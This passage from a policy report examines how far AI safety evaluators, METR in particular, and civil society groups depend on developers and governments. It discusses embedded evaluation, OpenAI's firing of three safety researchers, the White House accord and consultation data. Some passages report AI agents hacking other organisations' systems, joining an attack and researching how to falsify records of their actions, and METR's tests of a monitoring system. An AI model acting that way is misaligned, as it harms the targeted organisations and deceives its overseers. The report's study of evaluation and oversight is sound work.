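With permanent access, evaluators would not have to earn each new invitation. But a company that grants access voluntarily can end it, and an evaluator who works beside the same people for years may find it harder to embarrass them. Kalkar and colleagues worry that embedding will make evaluation on the developers' terms seem normal and keep it focused on the developers' concerns.

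Anthropic's early terms look fairly generous. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i test sui suoi LLM a valutatori esterni* reports that embedded evaluators may publish without the company's editorial control, and that Anthropic says it cannot redact conclusions merely because they are unfavourable. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), a hostile article, reports that METR's first engagement after the pledge was to last eight weeks and cover four incidents in which Anthropic's models had hacked into other organisations' systems.

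A CNBC article (Formosa Deportiva, *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026) noted that other questions were still open in October, even though a voluntary White House accord had encouraged companies to work with evaluators. Nobody had settled how to fund the evaluators, how much access they would get or whom they would report to. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the problem was money, since evaluators need a viable business model.

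Anderson Morris reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI companies to slow down development* that Amodei also asked developers to set common safety standards voluntarily. If a joint body of developers writes the standards, embedded evaluators may be checking a company against criteria it helped choose. They could then truthfully report full compliance without saying whether the criteria were strict enough.

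### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Within about three weeks of Altman's pledge, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation, according to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. The researchers gave their own accounts on X on 8 October.

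Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI said it fired him for the way he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He added that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his warnings that developers were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

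Balesni had also worked on the investigation. He wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. OpenAI said it fired Wang for accessing an executive's email, a reason unrelated to evaluators, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR report. Wang replied that she had once needed the inbox for work and could not get the IT department to remove her access.

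OpenAI denies firing anyone for raising safety concerns. It told NPR that all three had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It released an internal memo that "strongly" agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' open letter, including one to keep the promise on embedded evaluators. On 9 October, OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

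Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right, because OpenAI has not publicly described the specific breaches and the researchers can't prove its motive. Whoever is right, the dismissals could reduce evaluators' access. An evaluator with every relevant file still needs employees to explain what the files mean, and employees who don't know what they are allowed to say will probably say less. The open letter asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, which Mowshowitz considers an important early test of the company's intentions.

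Balesni worried that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to end its relationship with METR. There was no public sign of this by 22 October, when METR published a test of OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks on the test and found several new vulnerabilities. This is only modest reassurance, because they may have finished the work before the firings.

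### Safeguards for access and publication

AEF-1, a 2025 standard, sets out minimum conditions for credible third-party evaluations. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises the standard as saying that evaluators must at least be able to put open-ended queries to a model, and have enough computing power for repeated tests and enough time. They should also control the scope, methods and presentation of results, and be open about how they worked. METR's Hugging Face investigation did well on computing power but fell short on access and scope, because METR could not query the main model and OpenAI set the dates.

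Adan and colleagues point out that an evaluator that meets these conditions once may not be able to meet them again. Their framework treats donated money as under the evaluator's control while the grant lasts, but a company's free credits as only partly so, because the provider can withdraw them. By that standard, METR's funding is secure, although its access is not.

The team applied the framework to 12 African evaluation projects. Groups that designed their own tests but did not control the computing power, data or models were never rated more than partially independent. The scoring partly guarantees this result, because it counts evaluators as fully independent only if they can keep working without risking their access. The study is therefore better evidence of how often evaluators lack control than of how that affects their findings.

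Public registers of conflicts would make some ties easier to see. Epoch AI's *Support us* page lists clients with the year and subject of the work, including model evaluations for xAI in 2025 and a small pilot for Anthropic in 2024. The list also includes METR, which wanted a software engineering benchmark, so a register can show ties between evaluators too. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes mandatory disclosure of financial relationships. But a register limited to payments would show no tie between METR and OpenAI, so registers should also list free credits, access agreements and rights to redact.

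*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that embedded evaluators report at least quarterly, that developers have a narrow right to redact sensitive information, and that developers give reasons when they refuse a request. Serious concerns that a developer fails to resolve would go to its board or another oversight body. A fixed schedule would also make a silent exit harder, because readers would notice a missing quarterly report.

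*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes standard terms of engagement, so that companies can't shop around for a favourable auditor. Its many authors include staff of METR and Apollo, who know from experience where developers can apply pressure. But their organisations would also gain work if audits became routine.

Requiring developers by law to hire evaluators could make evaluators less dependent on developers' goodwill. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Kalkar and colleagues. California has created an official status for qualified evaluators but does not require developers to use them. Even in Illinois, if the developer can choose someone else, an auditor that hopes for next year's contract will have a reason to please the developer. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to be paid from a common fund instead of directly by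 the developers they evaluate. That would remove the incentive only if developers also lost the power to pick their evaluators.

Legal protection matters most for evaluators no company has invited. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* favours safe harbours for third-party evaluators. A safe harbour could protect someone who tests a public product in good faith, but it would not give them access to an unreleased model.

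### Limits on income from one client

A rule could also cap the share of an evaluator's income that comes from any one developer. If a hypothetical evaluator had an annual budget of $13.6 million, equal to METR's contributions in 2024, and $2 million of it was a fee from one developer, that fee would be 14.7% of the budget. The evaluator would break a 10% limit but stay just within a 15% one, though small changes in what the rule counts can reverse that result.

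| What the limit measures | Calculation | Share | 10% limit | 15% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fee, as a share of all income | $2m of $13.6m | 14.7% | Broken | Met |
| The fee plus $400,000 of free credits, with the credits also counted as income | $2.4m of $14m | 17.1% | Broken | Broken |
| The fee, as a share of fee income only, if all clients together pay $4 million | $2m of $4m | 50% | Broken | Broken |
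| The fee, as a share of all income in a year when donations raise the total to $30 million | $2m of $30m | 6.7% | Met | Met |

If all income counts, an evaluator can reduce a developer's share by finding donors, which makes sense if the aim is to ensure that the evaluator could survive without that client. Counting only fees is stricter, and may be fairer where donations pay for separate research and could not support the testing staff. METR would score 0% for every developer under either method. An income limit helps an evaluator that relies on a client's fees, but it does not help one that relies on a developer for access.

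### Whether the need for access makes evaluators mild

METR depends on developers for access but not for money, so it is a useful test of whether access alone affects what an evaluator publishes. Its own statements suggest that it does. In the 2026 pilot, METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. While preparing the Hugging Face report, it knew that it might discourage developers from calling in outside investigators, and this influenced its decisions about drafting and redactions.

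The effect looks limited, since METR still told the public that about 700 of OpenAI's agents had joined the attack and that agents had researched ways to falsify records of their actions. METR's worry about discouraging developers also differs from a fear of losing its own access. If companies stopped inviting any evaluators, the public would learn less about future incidents, so a group that cared only about the public might make the same compromise.

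If fees mattered more than access, Apollo Research should be milder than METR, but their public positions in autumn 2026 were similar. Both published testimony to the US Senate on 30 September about the risks of AI agents, and Apollo argued that outside testing is meaningful only with embedded evaluators. This fits with payment making little difference, but the comparison covers only two organisations, and both would benefit from wider access. It also leaves out what they wrote about particular developers, where a fee would be most likely to matter.

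Developers may invite only evaluators who were already moderate, which could also explain the pattern. Personal connections may influence those invitations. The Blaze, citing the New York Post, objects that METR grew out of an organisation whose leader had been Amodei's housemate and colleague. This might help explain why Anthropic trusts METR, but The Blaze does not identify any finding that METR toned down.

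Comparing the private reports that METR gives developers with the public versions could help show whether its need for access affects what it publishes. If passages that embarrass a company were removed more often than equally confidential passages that are not embarrassing, the need for access would be a likely cause. A neutral reader would have to see both versions, which developers could permit under the same confidentiality rules that bind METR. A comparison with METR's assessments of DeepSeek and Qwen would be less revealing, because METR knows far less about those companies' internal practices and so may have less to criticise.

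Evaluators can reply that they must show restraint for their findings to be believed. Apollo Research commits to communicating in a "clear, measured, and rigorous manner". METR had to analyse the Hugging Face transcripts with AI agents that were often unreliable, so strong language about uncertain findings would have been reckless. Its misreading of "PHASEONE" shows how easily a team can get such material wrong. If METR had published that mistake, OpenAI could have used it to cast doubt on METR's correct findings.

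This reply explains well why METR left out claims it could not defend, but not why it let companies leave the pilot silently or set a high bar for contesting redactions. Both choices could keep even well-supported facts from the public, and they look more like concessions to get companies to take part. An evaluator concerned only with accuracy would also drop weak claims that flattered a developer as readily as those that embarrassed it. METR's account of the pilot mentions only the unflattering ones, so a count of both kinds would help show how much of its restraint comes from scientific caution.

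## Governments as funders, partners and sources of pressure

A government can limit a group's autonomy by paying it, giving it a part in making policy, or threatening it, and AI groups have experienced all three. METR, for example, receives income from British and European AI bodies. In October 2026, President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the force is expected to work with public interest groups, among others, and to report within 120 days. That July, six members of the House of Representatives had asked the Justice Department to investigate AI advocacy groups with foreign links.

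A group can decline a grant or leave a committee, but it can't opt out of an investigation. Scores for money, access and staff therefore don't capture threats such as investigations, and a group that scores 0 on all three may still have good reason to keep quiet. Researchers should record threats separately, with the date, the official responsible and the groups named. They should also score each government separately, as they do each developer, because METR's income from the UK and the EU doesn't show how freely it can criticise the US government.

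### The White House Accord and its auditors

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general. Under the accord, each company is to monitor its models during training and use. An internal team, and then an independent outside auditor or evaluator, is to check that the monitoring works. An independent committee of the company's board is to oversee the reports from both.

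Trump called the accord that top tech firms signed to "self-police" AI development "morally binding", but it carries no penalties and no federal agency supervises it. Some of its measures were already in place or promised, according to WBOI's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

The accord set no date for hiring auditors. On 3 December, officials met the companies and announced that each would "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) adds that the companies aim to have their board committees review compliance by 31 January 2027.

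The companies choose their own auditors, and National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the document gives the government no say in the choice. The document also sets no standards for an auditor's qualifications or independence, and does not require companies to publish the audit results.

The accord has no common rule on payment either. Anthropic pays Accenture, its first embedded evaluator, directly, but is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funds, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture and Anthropic have also run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

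OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, and presented them as supporting its commitments under the accord. Apollo usually charges developers and METR does not, so the accord's "external auditor" may be either a paid contractor or a donor-funded nonprofit. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* objects that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The accord's wording is loose enough that a company might still count such projects as meeting it.

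The accord therefore gives evaluators more work without making them less dependent on developers. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites Germany's technical inspectors as a model for a different arrangement. More than 20 entrepreneurs founded the first inspectors' association after a brewery's boiler exploded in 1865. A jointly founded body relies less on any one client, though it can still rely on the industry.

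Advocacy groups have had a smaller role than the companies. In August 2026, the White House declined to publish a framework for evaluating AI models that it had reviewed with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, as Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to release it. The letter opens by thanking the administration for its efforts on AI, which may be tact or may reflect the groups' hope of being consulted. Without access to the framework, groups can't say much about whether it is too lenient towards developers.

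### Federal pressure on AI advocacy

Since 2025, members of Congress and federal prosecutors have pressured some groups that campaign against data centres and a funder linked to them. Much of the case against these groups comes from the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank. The institute alleges that charities with foreign ties have put more than $2 billion into American advocacy, and that a significant portion now goes to organisations driving the campaign against data centres. It also accuses a network around Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman living in Shanghai, of promoting Chinese interests.

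In June 2026, three Republican leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked the FBI and the president's science advisers for a briefing on foreign influence. In the committee's press release, *Chairmen Guthrie, Joyce, and Latta Request Investigation of Foreign Adversaries' Efforts*, the chairman said Americans deserved to know who was "bankrolling" the campaign.

In its July letter to the Justice Department, the Office of Rep. Gooden (2026) goes further and asks whether any organisation engaged in "lobbying or public advocacy related to AI infrastructure or export controls" should register as a foreign agent. The office is worried about opposition to American AI, but that wording also covers groups that want stricter controls on chip exports to China.

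These letters are requests that officials can ignore, but other measures are compulsory. Congress issued subpoenas in July after the People's Forum, BreakThrough News and Tricontinental refused a committee's requests for documents, according to RedState's *Congress Follows the Money Behind Anti-Data Center Push* (2026). In September, two House chairmen asked the Treasury and the tax authority to investigate groups in the network, and one of them said groups should lose their tax-exempt status for violations.

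A federal grand jury is also examining Singham's funding of left-wing nonprofits for possible fraud and money laundering, according to JNS's *Justice Dept launches grand jury probe into Shanghai-based businessman*. The investigation covers funding for causes far removed from AI, including anti-Israel activism, so counting it as an attack on AI advocacy alone would be misleading. It may still frighten AI groups with the same donors.

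The published evidence of foreign direction is thin. According to E&E News' *Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition*, the reports behind the June letter cite funding relationships, overlapping messages and ideological alignment. TechRadar's *Republicans call on FBI to investigate anti-datacenter sentiment as a Chinese psyop* reports that another group, Power the Future, thought campaigns in three states used language too similar to be coincidental. But the shared themes included water, energy and utility bills, which people near data centres could easily raise without coordinating. OpenAI banned accounts, probably run from China, that produced posts against data centres, but it did not describe ordinary opposition as foreign-directed.

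Sam Lyman, who wrote the Bitcoin Policy Institute's reports, is a former adviser and chief speechwriter to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Domino Theory's *Report Alleges Chinese Influence Behind the AI Data Center Pushback*. In their September letter, the two chairmen asked Bessent to act partly on the basis of Lyman's research. This connection doesn't make the findings wrong, but it does make the research and the government response less independent of each other than they appear.

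AI groups might fear federal action like that taken in related fields. The US administration tried to deport Imran Ahmed, whose Center for Countering Digital Hate studies harmful content online. JURIST's *US federal judge blocks deportation bid against online disinformation researcher Imran Ahmed* reports that he accused officials of punishing him for his research and advocacy.

Government pressure can also reach a group through its donors. Three sponsors of donor-advised funds restricted or stopped payments to the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group, after the Justice Department indicted it in April 2026, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Raises Concerns Over Donor-Advised Fund Restrictions*. Anthropic employees may make many of their future gifts through such funds, so an AI group facing charges could lose income long before a court reached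 a verdict.

Rival campaigners have also attacked Coefficient Giving. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* discusses a report by the Bull Moose Project, an advocacy group, that puts Coefficient at the centre of a network of donors spreading "doomerism". The head of Build American AI, which Leading the Future funds, made similar accusations. These attacks are not state pressure, but they may lead to it, since members of Congress based their data-centre letters on reports from advocacy groups.

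None of this shows that AI groups have become quieter. If the threats worked, groups with foreign donors should have softened more after June 2026 than similar groups with only American donors. This comparison would understate the effect if groups that officials never named also held back.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's institute influences outside groups mainly through money and shared research. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and it is best known for testing frontier models before release. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) classes it as a national body for "pre-deployment evaluation". Its first round of grants for systemic AI safety offered outsiders up to £200,000 per project. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a research fund of about £15 million whose backers include Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business.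 A researcher with a grant from this fund is tied to the British state and possibly, indirectly, to a developer, so a record that lists only the institute as the funder would be incomplete.

In February 2025, the government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would concentrate on serious risks, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks and commit crimes, and a new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office. Research on keeping advanced AI under human control continued, as the Alignment Project shows. The change mattered most for groups that study discrimination. They lost a possible partner, although no one had threatened them or cancelled a grant.

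This is selection by subject, but it could also become influence if a group that studied biased hiring software switched to cybersecurity because more money was available there. Comparing groups' research topics before and after February 2025 would help distinguish selection from influence. Such a switch would not by itself show a softer attitude to developers, since a report on dangerous cyber capabilities can embarrass a company as much as one on bias.

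The institute has relied on developers' voluntary cooperation to test unreleased models, so it has the same problem as METR. It may prefer outside partners whom developers trust, even if no minister wants to protect the companies. Bommelaer de Leusse and Noro (2025) argue more broadly in *Civil Society* that states lack the talent and money to govern AI without help from private companies, and that competition between countries tempts states to side with their own AI companies.

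### Funding and consultation in the European Union

The EU supports rights groups partly through its Citizens, Equality, Rights and Values programme, which has a budget of about €1.55 billion for 2021 to 2027 and can fund digital rights among many other subjects. The programme can pay for a European network's running costs as well as single projects. Support for running costs is likely to create more dependence, because a group that loses it could also lose its office and permanent staff. But a group that worries about offending the European Commission has no obvious reason to avoid criticising an American developer, which the Commission may be trying to regulate.

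Digital-rights groups have criticised EU policy in public. In November 2021, European Digital Rights led 119 organisations in calling on the EU to put fundamental rights at the forefront of its AI Act, according to *Towards Civil Strategization of AI in Germany* (Jones, 2022). The Commission publishes its grants, so a researcher could check which of the 119 had EU money and whether those groups used milder language in their own statements.

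Civil society groups also took part in drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. They were among nearly 1,000 participants, but model developers also had separate workshops with the independent experts who led the drafting. The code specifies when developers need independent assessments, which evaluators had reason to welcome. Taking part may have been the best available way to bind the companies, so it does not show that a group had given in to them.

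Jones's study of Germany's AI strategy illustrates a more ordinary drawback of being consulted. The government's online consultation closed on 30 September 2018, after six expert meetings that month, and the strategy appeared less than seven weeks later. Civil society groups were short of money and staff, and both they and the ministries lacked expertise. Two of the four organisations Jones approached for interviews declined for lack of time and resources. A small group that spends a month answering officials' questions has less time to investigate companies, even if nobody has pressed it to soften its criticism. Jones interviewed only three people, so the study can't establish how common such problems are.

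### Chinese AI safety bodies

In China, a nonprofit association normally has to register with the authorities and find an official body willing to supervise it. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, calls itself a social enterprise. China has no national legal form for social enterprises, so they often operate as companies. Companies don't need an official supervisor under this rule, but they are still subject to the state's wider control over speech.

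Concordia and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that also builds models, have written a risk-management framework for developers. Concordia also publishes comparisons of the risks of leading models, including Chinese ones. A comparison in which a developer does badly would count as public criticism, step 3 on the scale of confrontation. This suggests that a Chinese group can criticise companies in technical terms. It has far less room for step 5, because the authorities restrict independent protest.

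The China AI Safety and Development Association is harder to count as civil society. It began in February 2025 as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, and its Chinese name describes it as a research network. It connects existing institutions, such as Tsinghua University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, many of which have official backing. Some members develop models, so if the association criticized developers, it would sometimes be criticizing its own members. It is safest to score the members separately and treat the association as partly official.

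These ties affect how foreigners view Chinese experts. In 2026, Zeng Yi, the dean of the Beijing institute, and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor, joined a panel that Senator Bernie Sanders held at the US Capitol on "the existential threat of AI". A letter from Senator Cotton's office described both as "Chinese government affiliates", while Gizmodo's *Republicans Claim Anti-Data Center Movement Is a Chinese Psy-Op* (2026) called them leading figures in their fields. Both descriptions can be accurate. Their taking part in the panel is weak evidence of independence, since Beijing had little reason to object to a discussion of AI's dangers in Washington. Public criticism of a Chinese developer that Beijing favours would be much better evidence.

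### When a government is in conflict with a firm

A tie to a government should make a group milder towards a firm only if the government wants the firm left alone. If the government is in conflict with the firm, the same tie could make the group bolder. In January 2021, for example, weeks after regulators opened an antitrust investigation into Alibaba, the state-backed China Consumers Association publicly accused technology companies of using algorithms to exploit shoppers. The association may have been acting on consumers' own complaints, but the timing is consistent with it feeling free to attack once the government had done so. Its confrontation with the companies therefore does not prove that it was independent of the state.

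In the United States, whether a group can expect government support or pressure may depend on which government it is dealing with. Federal politicians who regard data centres as part of a race with China have threatened the industry's critics. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". He also joined other states' attorneys general in urging the donor-advised funds to reconsider stopping payments to the Southern Poverty Law Center. A Californian group that criticises a developer might therefore expect trouble from Washington and support from its own state for the same criticism.

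State action against a firm could also improve evaluators' access to it. OpenAI announced its four assessors in the same week as California's lawsuit, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* concluded that political pressure had forced OpenAI to act. The lawsuit can't have started the process, because OpenAI was already finalising the contracts in early October. The accord is a more plausible source of pressure, though OpenAI's promise to embed evaluators also predated it.

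A researcher could test the effect of state ties by tracking groups close to California's government before and after the lawsuit. If they became more critical of OpenAI but not of Anthropic or Google, they might be following the state's lead. But the lawsuit also publicised new allegations about OpenAI, which could make any group more critical, so the change would suggest state influence only if it were larger than among groups without such ties.

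## Submissions, surveys and interviews on AI groups' positions

When a government consults on AI policy, firms and civil society groups comment on the same proposals, and many of their answers become public. Researchers have used these submissions, along with surveys and interviews, to compare what different groups want. The submissions show which rules a group would like a government to adopt, but these preferences are only a rough guide to how confrontationally the group acts towards a particular firm.

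### Firms and other groups in a European consultation

In 2020, a year before it proposed the AI Act, the European Commission asked the public what rules it should make for AI. Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2024), in *AI regulation in the European Union*, analysed 505 of the 1,216 responses, leaving out those from private citizens, organisations outside the EU and respondents who did not identify themselves. About 40% of the 505 came from companies and business associations.

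The Commission's questionnaire had respondents rate statements from 1 ("not important at all") to 5 ("very important"). Tallberg and colleagues averaged six answers about possible harms, such as discrimination, into a score for concern. They averaged six more, about mandatory requirements such as human oversight and record-keeping, into a score for how strict the respondent wanted the law to be. Their statistical model gives these averages:

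| Respondents | Concern about AI | Preferred strictness |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic institutions | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGOs, including consumer organisations | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, including trade unions and public authorities | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses were less worried than everyone else and wanted laxer rules, but even they rated mandatory requirements as important. Technology companies wanted rules about as strict as other businesses did. They seemed less worried than other businesses, though this difference was only marginally significant.

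The scores distinguish firms from their critics better than they distinguish the critics from one another. NGOs averaged 4.72 for strictness, close to the maximum of 5. A group that wanted better record-keeping and a group that wanted to ban most uses of AI could both have answered 5 to every question. The averages also can't show whether unions differ from NGOs, because they combine unions with public authorities. The original responses list unions separately, so a new analysis could compare the two.

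Tallberg and colleagues also scored the strength of each country's commercial AI sector from 0 to 10, using measures such as funding for start-ups. The gap between businesses and other respondents was wider where the sector was stronger. From the bottom of the index to the top, a business's predicted strictness score fell from about 4.4 to 4.1, and its concern score from about 4.1 to 3.8. The team had expected this because they thought firms in countries with stronger sectors have more to gain from a single European market, and other groups there have seen more of AI's harms. The data fit both reasons but don't test either directly.

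It is unclear how far this pattern applies to frontier AI. Most of the leading developers are American, so a Finnish group's view of OpenAI may have little to do with the strength of Finland's start-ups. The respondents also wrote more than two years before ChatGPT's release. Tallberg and colleagues acknowledge that some organisations may prefer to express their views in other ways. Groups that blockade offices, for example, may be less inclined to fill in a questionnaire.

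### Ten thousand comments to the White House

In February 2025, the White House asked for ideas for an AI Action Plan, which was to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. It published 10,068 responses. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, used a language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, to sort them by type of respondent and by worldview. The model could give each response up to two of six worldviews:

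- accelerationist
- responsible AI advocate
- open AI innovator
- safety advocate
- public interest AI
- national security hawk

The three researchers also read 45 submissions closely. They found that industry mostly wanted light regulation and a federal law that would override state laws, while civil society stressed accountability, civil rights and ways to seek redress. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, for example, asked for regular bias audits. The Electronic Frontier Foundation noted that state legislatures had begun to address fairness. Within industry, Microsoft and IBM stressed public trust, while venture capital firms opposed most new rules.

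The study defines "civil society" very broadly. The category contains 9,318 of the 9,583 comments the team kept, including those from private individuals, governments, trade associations and large companies outside technology. It also contains 20 of the 45 submissions the team read closely, but six of those came from industry associations and three from Johnson & Johnson, JPMorgan Chase and PepsiCo. Johnson & Johnson asked for voluntary standards, not compulsory ones. Only 11 of the 20 came from academic bodies, professional associations, advocacy groups and think tanks, so the conclusions about advocacy groups rest largely on a few submissions that the researchers selected.

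The automatic sorting also has weaknesses. Before choosing Gemini, the team compared its labels with those of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, and the two matched on about 99% of respondent types and 85% of worldviews. But two language models can make the same mistake, so agreement with human coders would be more reassuring. Gemini's input also identified who had written each comment, so it may have labelled a well-known group by its reputation.

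The results also depend on the model's instructions, which were to classify a comment as hawkish if it emphasised American leadership in international competition, even if it also discussed managing risks. A safety group that appealed to patriotism to get a hearing from the Trump administration could therefore be placed in the same category as a defence contractor.

The most hostile comments fit the classification scheme worst. Gemini discarded 485 comments as unserious, off-topic or too vague, including one that called AI "a huckster scam". Another 463 comments in the civil society category got only one valid label. Many accused developers of stealing creative work, and some wanted AI development to stop. Discarding vague comments makes sense when studying policy ideas, but a study of confrontation would need a category for people who want no AI industry at all.

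### Wanting strict law is different from confronting a firm

Anthropic was the most vocal safety advocate that Carvão and colleagues identified. It told the White House that developers like itself should be required to test their systems if there was evidence of critical national security risks. A nonprofit that asked for the same requirement would have agreed with Anthropic. The model had only six labels to choose from, so it might also have labeled a group that wanted Anthropic to shut down as a safety advocate.

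A demand for strict law counts as confrontation, step 4 on the five-step scale, only when a firm opposes that law. Common Sense Media and OpenAI, for example, were partners in backing a ballot measure that called for binding rules.

An association of illustrators could sue a developer under existing copyright law without wanting any new regulation. Its submission to a consultation would look moderate despite its confrontational lawsuit. A digital-rights group might oppose a strict AI law for fear of government censorship and still publish damaging reports about the companies the law would regulate.

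A group's stance on particular provisions also matters more than its reasons for wanting a law. In the American consultation, OpenAI, Google and Meta all asked for federal rules that would override state laws, so a group that publicly defended one of those state laws opposed all three firms on a specific, binding measure. Researchers could compare each group's comments with each firm's, provision by provision, to measure how much they disagree. That would be much more useful here than knowing the group's general worldview. Researchers would still need evidence of what the group did next, since a group can disagree with a company without campaigning against it.

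Surveys that ask groups to rank policies have the same limitation. *10 AI Governance Priorities* (Jeanmaire, Galissaire and colleagues, 2025) reports how 44 organisations ranked ten proposals after the AI Action Summit in Paris. The list was based on suggestions from 61 people at an event during the summit. Each organisation's first choice earned 10 points, its second 9, and so on.

Legally binding "red lines" for dangerous systems came first with an average of 7.25 points. Mandatory outside audits came second with 6.52, and regular summits came last with 3.16. Ranking forces respondents to choose between options, whereas the European questionnaire let them call everything very important. But the ten averages add up to 48.8 points, and they would add up to 55 if every organisation had ranked all ten items, so some apparently left items unranked.

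A high average can hide sharp disagreement, though Jeanmaire and colleagues treat it as a sign of consensus. If 70% of the organisations had put red lines first and 30% had put them last, the average would have been 7.3. The proposal on labour protection also covered sustainability and equity, so its low score of 3.57 is weak evidence of how the respondents view workers' demands. Because the survey was anonymous, nobody can check whether the organisations that most wanted red lines also took action against developers.

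### Linking positions to funding

Neither Tallberg and colleagues nor Carvão and colleagues recorded who funds the groups. *Hall of Mirrors* matched comments to corporate grants in other industries. A researcher could do something similar for AI with the coded data Carvão's team has published, which name the respondents and mark the nonprofits. Matching those nonprofits to funders' grant lists could show whether groups that received money from a developer took positions closer to that developer's own.

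To tell whether grants changed groups' positions or funders chose groups that already held those positions, the researcher would also need comments the same groups made before their grants, ideally on similar proposals. The researcher would first have to remove comments from private individuals, who have no organisational funding to record.

*Profiles of Civil Society Organizations Shaping AI Governance*, a paper for a conference in April 2026, groups American organisations into clusters by their roles, policy areas and approaches to AI governance. The conference's public listing gives only a one-sentence overview, with no sample size or results. These clusters could help explain confrontation only if the "roles" leave out tactics such as suing or protesting.

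### What groups report about money and access

Lack of money may keep groups from confronting companies even when no funder has asked them to hold back. *Pathways to Inclusion* (Gálvez Callirgos, 2025) surveyed 85 organisations for Globethics, an ethics organisation in Geneva. Most were in Africa, and the rest were mainly in Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia. Forty-two had worked on AI governance through research collaborations and 21 through public campaigns, but only five had used legal challenges. The survey counted universities as civil society, which helps explain the high figure for research.

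A majority of respondents said limited funding was the main thing preventing them from acting as a counterweight to powerful companies and governments, and over half cited a lack of technical expertise. Lawsuits are expensive, so a group may avoid them because it lacks money rather than because it depends on a developer. A grant from a donor with no stake in AI could help show which reason applies. A group that had been quiet for lack of money should become more confrontational after the grant, while a small grant would probably make less difference to a group that feared losing a developer's support.

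Organisations that had recently taken part in AI governance rated their own influence at 3.2 out of 5 on average. Yet respondents ranked civil society as the least influential actor in the field, below large technology companies and regulators in rich countries. Groups may rate their own work more favourably than the rest of the sector's. Gálvez Callirgos had no outside measure of influence to compare with these ratings.

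Many groups take no position on AI. CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil society organisations, received 293 survey responses from its members and interviewed seven experts. According to CIVICUS's *Advocating for AI Accountability and Governance*, only 17% of respondents' organisations sought to influence how others develop, use or regulate AI. About a third said they would like to, and nearly half did no such work. A researcher who samples groups from consultations or lawsuits will therefore study an active minority, and may miss groups that funding or fear has kept out of the debate.

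One of the experts, Disha Verma, who works on technology policy in India, said there was "way too much money to do favourable work on AI". In her account, groups that help build guardrails or advise on regulation can find many funders, but those that ask whether the police should use AI at all find almost none. This is one person's view of one country, but if she is right, many critical projects never get started, and lists of successful applicants would not show this.

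Respondents to the CIVICUS survey also reported obstacles that have more to do with governments and secrecy than with funders. Some feared that criticising official surveillance would lead to intimidation or to losing their legal registration. Lack of information about where organisations use AI was a problem for 45% of respondents, and lack of information from developers about how their systems work was a problem for 38%. A group that can't find out what a company is doing may seem less confrontational because it has nothing specific to criticise.

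CIVICUS's *AI and Civil Society* reports that most of the respondents, 230 of them, also use AI products, mostly for limited tasks such as help with research. They depend on developers much less than evaluators who need access to an unreleased model, because a group can usually switch to another product and criticise the company that made the first.

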